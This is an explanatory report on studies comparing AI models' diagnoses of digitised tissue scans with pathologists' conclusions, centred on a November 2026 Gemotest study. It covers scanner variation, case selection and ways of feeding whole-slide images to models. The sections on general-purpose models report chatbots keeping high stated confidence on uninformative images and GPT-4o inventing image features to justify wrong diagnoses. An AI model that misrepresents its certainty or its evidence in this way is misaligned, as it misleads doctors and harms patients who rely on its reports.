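# Comparing AI diagnoses of tissue scans with a pathologist's: the November 2026 study of 200 scans

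## How tissue is diagnosed, and what the November 2026 study did

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from solid tissue. A doctor removes a piece of tissue, and a laboratory cuts it into thin slices, colours them and mounts them on glass. A pathologist, a doctor who specialises in this work, studies the slices under a microscope and records what disease, if any, is there. Doctors often wait for this diagnosis before starting treatment, especially when they suspect cancer. Over the past decade, many laboratories have also begun to scan their glass slides into digital images, which an AI model can use to make its own diagnosis.

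In November 2026 Arina Leiman, a pathologist at the Russian laboratory company Gemotest, described two experiments that compared AI diagnoses with a pathologist's. (Her surname, Лейман in Russian, is also spelled Leman.) Two AI models diagnosed 200 images, and their answers at least partly agreed with the pathologist's in 8% to 43% of cases, depending on what other information they had about the patient. Leiman concluded that it is too early to trust AI fully with diagnosis. To interpret these percentages, a reader needs to know what such an image contains, what a pathologist's answer consists of and what sorts of model might have been used.

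### From tissue to scan

Tissue reaches the laboratory as a biopsy or as surgical material. A biopsy is a small sample that a doctor takes from a lesion to find out what it is; most of the lesion usually stays in the patient. Surgical material comes from an operation to remove the whole lesion, ideally with a rim of healthy tissue around it. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a guide to the field for computer scientists, point out that nobody can usefully examine every part of a large specimen such as an entire lung or colon. The pathologist first looks at it with the naked eye, describes and measures whatever seems abnormal, and uses the clinical and radiological findings to help choose which parts to examine more closely. So even a slide that comes with no other information reflects somebody's judgement about where the disease is likely to be.

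Tissue starts to break down once it loses its blood supply, so technicians fix it, normally in a formaldehyde solution that links its proteins together and firms it up. They draw the water out with alcohol and xylene, let paraffin wax soak in, and set the piece in a block of wax. They then use a cutting instrument called a microtome to shave off sections 2 to 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, float them on water and lift them onto glass. The sections are almost transparent, so technicians stain them, routinely with haematoxylin and eosin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. If the diagnosis is still unclear, the pathologist can order other stains, including antibodies that mark one particular protein.

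All this leaves folds, air bubbles and uneven colour on the finished slide. A pathologist who gets a bad slide can usually have the laboratory repair it or cut a fresh section from the block. Dammak and colleagues stress that an algorithm cannot do this and must work with the image it gets.

A scanner makes that image by photographing a slide tile by tile and stitching the tiles together, as Li describes in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*. The resulting scan, technically called a whole-slide image, often takes up 1 to 3 gigabytes at 40× magnification. The file holds the picture at several resolutions so that a viewer can zoom in and out as on an online map.

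Two scanners with the same magnification can record different amounts of detail. Dammak and colleagues give the example of two 40× scanners, one with pixels that cover tissue half a micron wide and the other with pixels that cover a quarter of a micron. For a piece of tissue 20 by 15 millimetres, the first would produce a scan of 1.2 billion pixels and the second a scan of 4.8 billion. Colour and focus also depend on the scanner, and Li calls regular calibration essential. Scans of the same slide can therefore differ a good deal, which matters here because the researchers Leiman described used three scanners.

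AI software usually processes a scan of that size by cutting it into thousands of tiles, according to *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about scans.

### The pathologist's report

The pathologist's written answer starts with the referral data, which the treating doctor wrote when sending the tissue. This typically includes the patient's age and sex, the symptoms, the findings so far, the part of the body the sample comes from, and the question the doctor wants answered. The pathologist then describes how the specimen looks to the naked eye and under the microscope, and ends with a conclusion that names the disease.

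The conclusion is longer after a cancer operation. The pathologist gives the type of tumour, its grade (how abnormal the cells look), how far it has grown into the surrounding tissue, and whether the cut edges are free of tumour. Many conclusions report something other than cancer, such as inflammation, a harmless polyp or healthy tissue. Sometimes the pathologist doesn't reach a firm answer and asks for more stains or another biopsy.

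This makes it awkward to compare a model's answer with a report. A report might conclude "moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma of the colon, margins clear" (adenocarcinoma is a cancer of gland-forming cells). A model that answers "adenocarcinoma" has the type right but leaves out the organ, the grade and the margins. A model that answers "adenocarcinoma of the stomach" has the type right but the organ wrong. The answer "cancer" would be true, but it leaves out even the type. Whoever compares them has to decide which of these answers count as agreement, and a lenient judge and a strict one could get very different percentages from the same answers.

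### General-purpose and pathology-trained models

Two kinds of AI model could produce such answers. General-purpose models, which run the familiar chatbots, have learned from text and images of every kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested six of them on images of breast tissue: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.3, xAI's Grok 4.2 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. Their training probably included some pictures of stained tissue, but their developers did not build them around such pictures. They are convenient because a doctor can type in anything that seems relevant, such as the organ or the patient's age, and get an answer in sentences.

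A pathology-trained model has learned mainly from tissue scans. Older ones worked from images alone. According to *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a review of the field, developers increasingly add other material, such as pathologists' reports and molecular data. The review's examples include PLIP, which matches pathology images with written descriptions, and mSTAR, which combines scans with reports and measurements of gene activity. The review cautions that evidence that the extra material helps still comes largely from particular datasets and needs checking in other hospitals and patient groups.

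The largest example among these sources is PRISM2, which Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) describe in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*. They trained it on 2.3 million scans and 14 million pairs of questions and answers derived from 700,000 pathology reports. A model with that training can hold something like a conversation about a slide, so a reader who knows only that "an AI" replied in words to a scan and a line of clinical information can no longer tell whether it was a chatbot or a specialised system.

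The PRISM2 numbers come to roughly three scans for every report, because a pathologist reports on a patient's whole case, which often includes several slides. If an experimenter gives a model one scan from such a case and marks its answer against the report on the whole case, the model has less information than the pathologist had.

### The two experiments

The only first-hand account of the study found so far is a short interview that RT, the Russian state-funded broadcaster, published on its Russian-language site on 7 November 2026. In the interview, *Врач Лейман* ("Doctor Leiman"), Anastasia Belousova (2026) describes Leiman as a pathologist at Gemotest's Centre for Morphological Research and writes that researchers carried out two experiments on 200 scans of biopsy and surgical material.

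According to Leiman, the researchers compared the answers of two AI models with a pathologist's *zaklyucheniya*. The Russian word can mean the whole written report or only the conclusion at the end of it, and outlets have translated it differently. In either case, the pathologist's diagnosis was the reference standard against which the researchers judged whether an AI answer matched. They digitised the slides on three different scanners.

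In one of the two experiments, the models assessed the samples in three modes. With only the image, their answers agreed fully or partly with the pathologist's in 8% of cases. The figure rose to 30% when the researchers named the organ the sample came from, and to 43% when they added clinical data from the referral. The third mode most likely included the organ as well, since Leiman speaks of "adding" the clinical data, and a referral would normally name the organ anyway.

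Leiman concluded that telling a model where the tissue came from and why the doctor sent it can noticeably improve its answers. She also said that the neural network was still wrong in a number of cases, which is a mild description. Even in this mode, the best of the three, only 43% of the answers agreed at least in part with the pathologist's, so 57% did not agree at all.

Leiman also found that the model could give different answers for the same sample when it was scanned on different devices. She did not say how often this happened or how much the answers differed. Her description would fit either a change between two closely related tumour subtypes or a change from cancer to no cancer, which would be far more serious for the patient. She thinks AI can suggest hypotheses that a doctor may have missed, but that the doctor should make the final decision.

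### How reliable the account is

Leiman's account is more credible because she spoke under her own name and position, about her own field, and gave definite percentages without claiming much for them. But RT's item is a brief doctor's comment of a few hundred words, which leaves little room for detail.

It is unclear whose study this was. Belousova refers to "researchers". Leiman first says "they compared", as if other people had done the work, but a few lines later she says "our experiment". This suggests that Gemotest ran the study, or at least that Leiman took part in it, but doesn't establish either.

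Searches of the web, news sites, the medical index PubMed and the preprint server arXiv found no paper, preprint or company report with these results. One could exist on Gemotest's website or in a Russian pathology journal that those searches do not reach. Researchers also sometimes talk to the press before they publish. For now, nobody outside the study can check the percentages against data or a written method.

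Several other outlets published the figures, all taking them from RT. Yuzhny Federalny's *Врач Лейман* (2026) closely paraphrases RT's report and appeared the same afternoon. Lenta.ru's *Врач оценила возможность полностью полагаться на ИИ в медицинской диагностике* (2026) went up shortly before midnight. Two days later the Palestinian news agency Safa published an Arabic version, *تحذيرات من الاعتماد الكلي على الذكاء الاصطناعي في التشخيص الطبي* (2026). None of them adds a fact about the study, so all four reports of the 8% figure rely on one source.

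The retellings do introduce small changes, and a few of these alter the sense:

- Marina Sovina, who wrote the Lenta.ru piece, leaves out that there were two experiments. Her readers will suppose that all 200 scans went through all three modes, which Leiman did not say.
- Sovina also writes of the "accuracy" of the algorithms where Leiman spoke of agreement with a doctor. The two come to the same thing only if the doctor was always right and the scoring was strict.
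- In the Arabic text Safa has "models" being told the organ, in the plural, where the Russian has "the model". It also prints some of Belousova's narration as direct quotation from Leiman.
- All three outlets put the word "only" in front of 8%. Belousova did not.

The Russian interview is therefore the version to rely on. In it, a named specialist summarizes results that she knows but others have not seen.

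### What remains unreported

Some details may be missing because Belousova did not ask about them. The most basic gap is that Leiman does not give the models' names or versions, or say whether they were general-purpose, pathology-trained or one of each. A poor result from two chatbots would be weak evidence about specialised systems, and vice versa. The version matters because developers replace their models every few months.

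She also does not explain how the researchers gave the scans to the models. They might have supplied thousands of tiles, a single overview shrunk to the size of an ordinary photograph, or a few close-ups chosen by hand. A shrunken overview loses the detail of individual cells. With close-ups, the person who chose them has already found the suspicious area, and so has done part of the diagnosis for the model. She does not give the wording of the question either, which could matter a good deal, because "List the possible diagnoses" gives a model more chances of a partial match than "What is the diagnosis?"

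The results are not broken down by model. Leiman gives the three percentages for "the model", so they may belong to one of the two models or to both together. An average of 30% could come from two models at 30%, or from one at 10% and one at 50%. If the models differed that much, a laboratory would want to know which one had which result.

Leiman does not define "partial" agreement in the interview or say how many matches were full and how many were partial, so the 43% could be almost all correct diagnoses or almost all answers that got one element right. She also does not say who judged the matches, whether that person knew which mode an answer came from, or what the other answers looked like. Some of the 92% without agreement in the image-only mode may be replies that the model could not tell what an unlabelled patch of tissue showed, which fail to match the report but are not wrong diagnoses.

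It is also unknown how the 200 scans were divided between the two experiments. If all 200 went through the three modes and the figures are for one model, 8% is 16 answers out of 200. If the scans were split equally between the experiments, it is 8 out of 100. If the figures combine two models' answers on all 200 scans, it is 32 out of 400.

The number of separate samples is also uncertain. Leiman mentions a sample scanned on different devices, so at least some tissue appears to have gone through more than one scanner, which would mean the 200 scans came from fewer than 200 samples. If every slide had been scanned on all three scanners and every scan counted, the total would be a multiple of three, which 200 is not. Perhaps some slides were not scanned on all three, the researchers discarded some scans, 200 is a rounded figure, or it counts samples rather than scans.

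Leiman does not say what the second experiment was. A reasonable guess is that it compared scanners, since she reports a scanner effect and does not tie it to the three modes. But the researchers could equally have compared scanners in the first experiment and tested something else in the second.

Leiman describes the material only as "biopsy and surgical". She does not list the organs, give the numbers of cancers and harmless conditions, or say whether the researchers took cases as they arrived or picked out difficult ones. Agreement of 8% would be startlingly poor for common bowel cancers, but much less surprising for rare tumours that a pathologist could identify only with extra stains.

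## Choosing the samples and scanning them

The choice of cases can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model gets 90% of common diagnoses right and 20% of rare ones. It would score 72.5% on a set of 150 common cases and 50 rare ones, but 37.5% on a set of 50 common cases and 150 rare ones. From the overall score alone, a reader can't tell whether the model is poor or the cases were hard.

### Which cases to include

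Researchers can keep their preferences out of the choice by taking consecutive cases, meaning every eligible case that reached the laboratory in a given period. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, did this in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. They searched one hospital's archive for every report that mentioned prostate cancer, narrowed these to needle biopsies for suspected adenocarcinoma, and used all the eligible ones from mid-2013 to mid-2024. This gave them 339 slides from 185 patients. About 48% of the slides showed no cancer, so they could check for false alarms as well as missed tumours.

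A consecutive series of cases contains few rare diseases, so researchers who want to test a model on those diseases have to seek out cases. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, collected roughly 100 cases of each of 14 diagnoses, all sarcomas or conditions that resemble them. Sarcomas, cancers of connective tissues such as muscle, fat and bone, make up less than 2% of all cancers. A model's average score across the 14 diagnoses is a good test of whether it can tell them apart, but it doesn't predict how often the model would be right in routine work.

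Selection can also make a test too easy. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* used 150 prostate slides, of which 109 were malignant. More than half of the cancers belonged to the two highest grade groups, and only four belonged to the lowest. High-grade tumours are usually larger and easier to see, so a good overall detection rate on such a set is little evidence that a model can find small, low-grade cancers.

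How easy a disease is to see may matter as much as how rare it is. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a test by Dippel and colleagues on biopsies from the digestive tract. The best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes in the tissue.

A biopsy can be so small that the software fails to find the tissue on the slide. Moonemans, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots*, dropped 29 slides for this reason, whose average tissue areas were well under a square millimetre. An operation produces plenty of tissue, but the laboratory spreads it over many slides, and any one may show only the edge of the tumour or none of it. Leiman's figures combine biopsies and surgical material, so a weakness on one of them would not show.

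### One slide or the whole case

HISTAI, the public archive that Moonemans and colleagues used, holds 112,801 scans from more than 47,000 cases, or about 2.4 scans per case. They wanted to train a model on pairs of one scan and one report, so they discarded every case with more than one file. They also removed duplicates and cases with incomplete reports, which left 24,259 cases. Discarding cases with several files is an easy way to avoid marking a model against slides it never received, but cases that need only one slide are probably simpler than the rest.

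Even a case with one routine slide may have a diagnosis that rests on other tests. In the sarcoma study, at least three specialists reviewed each case using antibody stains, molecular tests and clinical information, while the models received one routine slide. On slides from the same laboratory as their training material, the best two models still named the right tumour about 93% to 94% of the time, averaged over the 14 diagnoses. However, they had trained on 835 slides with known answers and only had to choose among those 14 diagnoses, which gave them a large advantage over a model that has to name any disease in any organ.

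Muhammad Ali and colleagues avoided the mismatch by having pathologists regrade each scanned slide without seeing clinical information or the AI's answers. Some apparent AI errors were still doubtful. On nine slides, at least two of the three models had made a serious error when judged against two pathologists' diagnoses, such as calling harmless tissue a cancer of grade 2 or higher. A third pathologist then assessed these slides without seeing the earlier answers. By that assessment, 4 of one model's 5 errors disappeared, as did 8 of another's 9 and 6 of the last one's 7. The third pathologist would have wanted antibody stains to confirm the diagnosis on all nine slides.

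A model may therefore disagree with a report because the slide alone did not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Leiman's team could check how often this happened by giving a second pathologist only the same 200 scans. If that pathologist matched the original reports in only 60% of cases, 60% would be a fairer benchmark for the image-only result than 100%.

### How a scanner changes the image

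A scanner shines light through the slide, focuses it with a lens, records it on a sensor and processes the image with the manufacturer's software. According to *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025), differences in optics affect sharpness, differences in the light source affect contrast, and the software adds further differences, for example through compression.

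The easiest difference to see between scanners is colour. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* compares three scanners on breast tissue with an antibody stain. One gave warm colours and tended to saturate the strongly stained areas, another gave colder colours, and the third was fairly neutral but noisier. Such differences generally don't bother a pathologist, who knows what the stain should look like and adjusts.

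Scanners also differ in resolution. On the three 40× scanners in the Kurdistan study, a cell nucleus 8 microns wide would be about 36 pixels across on the finest and 31 on the coarsest. Compression then removes some detail, and manufacturers compress images differently. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review of a related field, adds that researchers often cut tiles out of the original file and save them as JPEGs, which loses more detail.

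These changes can affect the diagnosis because of how pathology-trained models usually work. The model turns each tile into an embedding, a long list of numbers describing the tile's appearance, and a smaller program turns the embeddings into an answer. *HERO* (2026) points out that if the embeddings contain information about the scanner, every program built on them inherits it.

A model can come to rely on that information because it is useful during training. Imagine that most of the liver cancers in a training set came from one hospital whose scanner gives a bluish tint. The tint would help to predict liver cancer, so the model would learn to use it. On scans from another hospital, the tint would be worthless or misleading. Embeddings do hold information about more than disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) tested seven models on prostate tissue and found that the embedding of a single tile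 was enough to identify which slide it came from 81% to 90% of the time.

### What tests on several scanners have found

An early study, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), found that models detected dividing cells in breast cancer much less accurately when their training and test images came from different scanners. The models' average F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.683 when the training images came from the same scanner as the test images and 0.325 when they came from a single different scanner.

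Today's pathology models have been trained on far more slides, but they are still sensitive to which scanner is used. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on each of five scanners, producing 1,920 scans. Because the slides were the same for every scanner, differences in the tissue or its staining could not explain the results. They tested 14 models on tumour grade and three routine laboratory markers, including one model trained on everyday photographs for comparison.

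The models' ability to rank patients, for instance from least to most likely to have a high-grade tumour, stayed much the same across scanners, but the probabilities shifted. This matters because software usually gives its answer by applying a cut-off to the probability. If every probability drops by 10 percentage points on a new scanner, the ranking is unchanged, but with a cut-off of 50%, a patient who drops from 55% to 45% gets the opposite answer. Thiringer and colleagues found that no model was reliably robust, and that bigger or newer models were not consistently better.

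Carloni and colleagues used 323 lung cancer specimens, six scanners and five models. The models predicted from the image whether the tumour had a mutation in EGFR, a gene doctors check when choosing treatment. For each specimen, the researchers divided the spread of a model's scores across scanners by the average score. This ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for two magnifications on one scanner. The ratios across scanners look alarming partly because the ratio becomes very large when the average score is close to zero.

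Yes-or-no answers vary less. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* reports on another model with what appears to be the same set of scans. That model's answers were consistent across five of the six scanners in 90.4% of cases. They were consistent in 92.9% of cases between two magnifications on one scanner, so changing the magnification alone reversed about 7% of the answers.

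The effect also depends on the model and the task. Chai and colleagues took eight cases of each of their 14 diagnoses, scanned the slides on three scanners, and trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images. They tested all the classifiers on images from just one scanner. Several models did noticeably worse when the training images came from a different scanner, but two, TITAN and UNI-v2, stayed accurate throughout. The choice of scanner seems to affect outlining a tumour less than diagnosing it. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, the average overlap between the model's outline and the reference stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners.

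### Why the Kurdistan study found so little difference

The Kurdistan study also used three scanners, two large ones and a cheap compact one, and scanned every slide on each. Its three AI models graded the cancers on the ISUP scale, which runs from 1 to 5 according to how aggressive the tumour looks. The researchers measured agreement between scanners with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The average kappa across pairs of scanners was 0.956, 0.929 and 0.905 for the three models. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others changed by one grade.

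This seems to conflict with Leiman's warning that a model could give different answers for the same sample on different devices. The measure may explain part of the conflict, because the researchers used a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. With harmless tissue and five grades as the possible answers, a one-step disagreement carries only a twenty-fifth of the penalty for a disagreement between the two ends of the scale. On the more detailed Gleason score, two of the three models averaged slightly below 0.90.

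The task was also much narrower. A model with six possible answers has few ways to give conflicting ones, compared with thousands for a model that can name any disease in its own words. A strict judge might even count two wordings of the same diagnosis as different answers.

Training probably also mattered. All three prostate models had learned to grade from 51,247 scans of prostate biopsies from Sweden and Norway. They also worked at one micron per pixel, about a quarter of the resolution the scanners recorded, which would have removed many of the differences in fine detail. Leiman's models are unnamed, and the interview doesn't indicate that anyone had trained them for the samples they received. Her observation and the Kurdistan result can both be correct. The Kurdistan study shows that a specialised model can give steady results across scanners on one well-defined task, but this is weak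 evidence about a general-purpose model asked for an open diagnosis.

### Repeating the same scan

What Leiman saw could also have come from the model rather than the scanners. Models that answer in words usually generate them partly at random, so they can give two different diagnoses for exactly the same file.

Random variation between runs can look like a large scanner effect. Suppose that for a given slide a model outputs "adenoma" 80% of the time and "carcinoma" 20% of the time, whichever scanner produced the image. Two runs will disagree 32% of the time. If the researchers run the model once on each of three scans, at least one output will differ from the others 48% of the time. They might then report that the scanner changed the diagnosis in nearly half of such samples, even though it had no effect.

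Real models vary in this way, though evidence from tissue scans is thin. *Multimodal large language models for oral lesion diagnosis*, a review, cites one study with only moderate repeatability (a kappa of about 0.53) and another in which ChatGPT-4o scored 0.834 on a different measure of agreement. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested several models on 94 cases, up to 20 times each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's first answer was right in 48.9% of cases and its most common answer over ten runs was right in 55.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro's results hardly changed.

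As a control, the researchers submit each scan several times, with the same question in a fresh conversation each time, and count how often the answers differ. They then count how often answers differ between scanners. Only the amount by which the second figure exceeds the first is evidence of a scanner effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* included five runs of every image for each model and condition but did not compare scanners.

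A more careful version would also scan the same slide twice on the same scanner, since focus can change between scans. Thiringer and colleagues came close to this: two of their five scanners were separate machines of the same model, and their images were indistinguishable to the eye. Leiman does not mention repeats of either kind, so her scanner finding could be a real device effect, random variation or both.

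### What can reduce scanner effects

The oldest remedy is colour normalisation, in which software adjusts every scan to a common palette before the model receives it. This can remove a colour cast but can't restore detail lost to the lens or compression. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), normalisation may also suppress colour differences that matter for the diagnosis. Chai and colleagues add that older methods can distort the tissue's appearance, while newer ones need a lot of training data and tend to do badly on slides from unfamiliar sources.

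Another approach is to train with the same tissue scanned on several scanners. Carloni and colleagues trained their system to give similar embeddings to scans of one specimen from different scanners, and different embeddings to scans of different specimens from one scanner. Variation between scanners fell by between 8% and 69% for all five models. Training on three types of scanner cut it by an average of 27% across all six types, and the benefit levelled off at five types. Including two similar scanners from the same manufacturer added little.

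Developers can apply the same idea to the underlying model, so that everything built on it benefits. A common measure is the robustness index from *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), which found shortcomings in all 20 models it tested. Among the tiles whose embeddings are most similar to a given tile's, the index compares how many show the same disease from a different hospital with how many show a different disease from the same hospital. A score of 1 means that none are of the second kind, and 0.5 means that the two kinds are equally common.

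*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that extra training raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 with no loss elsewhere. But according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, its preprint had no methods section as of September 2026, so other groups could not repeat the work. The latter paper publishes its own method, which raised the index of all seven models tested, most of them to around 0.9. However, the same index was used to decide which version of each model to keep, which inflates the result. The extra training also made the stated probabilities of several models less reliable, the same problem that Thiringer and colleagues had found.

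A laboratory can do little of this with a commercial chatbot, because it has no access to the model's inner workings. But it can always validate the model locally by testing it on the laboratory's own slides, from its own scanners, before relying on it. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol behind the Kurdistan study, sets out a useful way to do this. The researchers committed in advance to comparing 287 slides on five scanners and reporting the percentage of slides on which results differed between each pair of scanners. Muhammad Ali and colleagues suggest that laboratories without digital equipment could begin with a compact scanner.

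Local validation identifies problems but does not fix them, and a few hundred local slides will include hardly any rare diseases. The laboratory also has to repeat the validation whenever it buys a new scanner or the developer replaces the model.

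## Choosing the AI model and showing it the slide

Before a model can suggest a diagnosis, someone has to decide how to give it the scan. That decision limits which models are suitable, and a careless choice can make a good model look bad. Even a sharp, well-stained scan is of little use to a model that receives only a small part of it.

### Why a whole scan does not fit

An AI model that takes images typically splits each one into small squares, often about 16 pixels wide, and compares every square with every other. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 3,900 squares, which means roughly 15 million comparisons. A scan 100,000 pixels wide and 80,000 high has about 31 million squares and would need 64 million times as many comparisons.

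Developers do not build general-purpose models to process whole tissue scans. Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) note in *DALPHIN*, a comparison of AI models with pathologists, that most current models that answer questions about images cannot process a whole scan directly. File formats can also be a problem. For *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, the researchers had to convert small tissue pictures from TIFF to PNG before they could upload them to the chatbots' websites.

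### What a shrunken overview loses

The easiest solution is to shrink the scan to the size of an ordinary photograph. In *Using artificial intelligence to prioritize pathology samples*, Rienda, Vale and colleagues (2024) tested a cancer detector on scans whose pixels were each a quarter of a micron wide. At that resolution, a scan 100,000 pixels wide covers 25 millimetres of the slide. If it is reduced to 1,000 pixels wide, each new pixel is 25 microns wide and replaces 10,000 old ones with their average colour.

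| Structure | Actual width | Width in the scan | Width in the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell nucleus | 8 microns | 32 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| Small gland | 100 microns | 400 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Small area of cancer | 1 millimetre | 4,000 pixels | 40 pixels |
| Whole scan | 25 millimetres | 100,000 pixels | 1,000 pixels |

In the overview, a nucleus fills about a twelfth of one pixel. Pathologists judge whether a cell looks malignant largely from the size, shape and texture of its nucleus, and enlarging the overview does not recover these details. The small cancer still appears as a patch 40 pixels wide, but without visible nuclei or glands it is hard to distinguish from inflammation. The overview does keep the outline of the specimen and the broad arrangement of its layers, which may be enough to guess the organ. A model given only the overview is being asked for a diagnosis that most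 pathologists could not make from it either.

### Close-ups, tiles and agents

Close-ups keep the detail, and Lems and colleagues used up to four for each question, along with an overview of each slide. Every picture was kept to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The pathologist who had contributed the case, and so knew the diagnosis, chose the areas. Another pathologist then checked that the pictures contained enough to answer the questions, and added more where they did not.

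At full resolution, four pictures of that size would cover 1/2,000 of the scan in the example above, so whoever chooses them has already done a large part of the pathologist's work.

A system built for whole scans does not need anyone to choose which parts to show it. In PRISM2, the large pathology-trained model, software cuts the scan into tiles, and an existing model, Virchow2, turns each tile into an embedding. Another part of the system condenses thousands of embeddings into a short numerical summary, which a language model uses to answer a question in words. Vorontsov and colleagues trained the system on pathology reports so that the summary would keep the information that matters for a diagnosis. PRISM2 can also take several slides from one specimen together, which reduces the mismatch that arises when a report covers many slides but the model sees only one.

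Processing thousands of tiles takes a lot of computing. Alfasly, Uegami and colleagues (2026) add in *WILSON* that encoding each tile by itself separates fine detail from its surroundings. Their system combines regions of tissue at several magnifications into one image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. To check how much this loses, they ran an existing model on such composites and on conventional tiles, using four sets of slides. The scores differed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the composites scored higher on three of the four sets.

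The remaining option is an agent, a model that can request more images before it answers. It starts from the overview, requests an enlargement of one region, and then moves to another region, zooms in further or answers. This is similar to how a pathologist uses a microscope. A general-purpose model can work this way if someone writes the software that cuts out the requested regions.

An agent can miss a small cancer because it chooses which regions to open from an overview, where the cancer may look like a featureless patch. The example scan contains 8,000 fields of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so an agent that opened 40 of them at full resolution would cover 0.5% of it.

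An early mistake can also affect everything that follows. Lems and colleagues saw signs of this when they kept the models' earlier answers about a case in the conversation. The two general-purpose models did worse on multiple-choice questions this way than when each question was asked separately. In one case of actinic keratosis, a skin lesion, both gave a wrong diagnosis and then declined to answer the next question because it did not fit that diagnosis. Those models followed a fixed list of questions and did not control the view, but an agent also builds on its own earlier output.

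### How general-purpose models do on tissue images

The task in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* was a very simple diagnosis, deciding whether a breast image was benign or malignant. The researchers used 58 small images, 32 benign, and uploaded each one five times to each of six models in March 2026. Mean accuracy was 69.4%, compared with the 55.2% that answering "benign" every time would have scored.

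Accuracy varied widely around the mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 83.8% for ChatGPT 5.3, 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 47% for Grok 4.2. Grok's most common answer over the five runs was "malignant" for every image. By the same measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 19 of the 26 cancers. Haiku also gave conflicting answers on 86% of the images, compared with 3% for Gemini.

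Gemini's score may be inflated because the images have been public since 2008, and its training data could have included them along with the correct answers. Near-perfect results on recent, unpublished slides would be much stronger evidence.

The researchers also replaced each tissue image with a black-and-white map of some of its nuclei, which removed the colour, texture and surrounding tissue. Mean accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than tossing a coin. The models' stated confidence fell much less, from 79.8 to 67.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and with the maps it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A pathologist could hardly diagnose cancer from such a map either, but would say so. A doctor therefore can't use a chatbot's stated confidence to tell when it has too little information.

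Fluent explanations can mislead in the same way. In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) tested older models on images of single cells. When OpenAI's GPT-4o misidentified a blood cell, it often described features that were typical of the cell it had named but absent from the image. An expert rated 30% of its explanations for wrong answers as poor or misleading. GPT-4o also did worse than a small model built for blood cells, even after the researchers trained both on the same images.

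Some of these failures come from difficulty reading the images rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. In *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models*, Mavrych, Yousef and colleagues (2026) asked four models in mid-2025 to identify tissues and structures in 144 teaching images, a much easier task than diagnosis. Experts judged 80% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct but only 51% of Claude Sonnet 4's. In an earlier study that the paper cites, language models correctly answered 90% to 92% of written questions from a histology course.

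### Six tasks against 31 pathologists

Lems and colleagues ran a much broader test than the breast study did. They collected 300 cases with 130 different diagnoses from six countries, and asked up to six questions about each case. In September 2025 they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same test included PathChat+, an assistant trained for pathology, but its own developers ran the assistant and are among the paper's authors.

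For 115 of the cases, they also collected answers from 31 pathologists and trainees. The table compares each model with the specialists in this group who had more than ten years' experience in the relevant field.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PathChat+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the organ or tissue | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Say whether there is a tumour | Worse | Worse | No clear difference |
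| Say whether a tumour is benign or malignant | Worse | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Name the disease | Worse | Worse | No clear difference |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | No clear difference | Worse | No clear difference |
| Answer an open question about the case | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |

"No clear difference" means that chance could explain the gap, which does not prove that the model is as good as a specialist.

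GPT-5 had particular trouble identifying the organ. Its tissue recognition score, which included partial credit for near misses, was less than half the specialists' score. Gemini scored about 16% below the specialists and PathChat+ about 20% below. All three models did well on skin and badly on soft tissue such as fat and muscle. If Leiman's models had similar trouble, it would help explain why agreement rose so much when the researchers named the organ.

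The two general-purpose models also tended to make opposite mistakes. GPT-5 called 33.5% of malignant tumours benign, compared with 8.9% for Gemini. But Gemini called 19.6% of benign tumours malignant, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5's errors would leave more cancers untreated, and Gemini's would send more patients with benign tumours for further tests or treatment.

Lems and colleagues asked the models to name the disease, telling them only what tissue it was. Leiman's models scored 30% in a similar mode. PathChat+ did better than the non-specialists and about as well as the specialists, although no model matched the specialists on rare cancers. GPT-5 did worse than the non-specialists.

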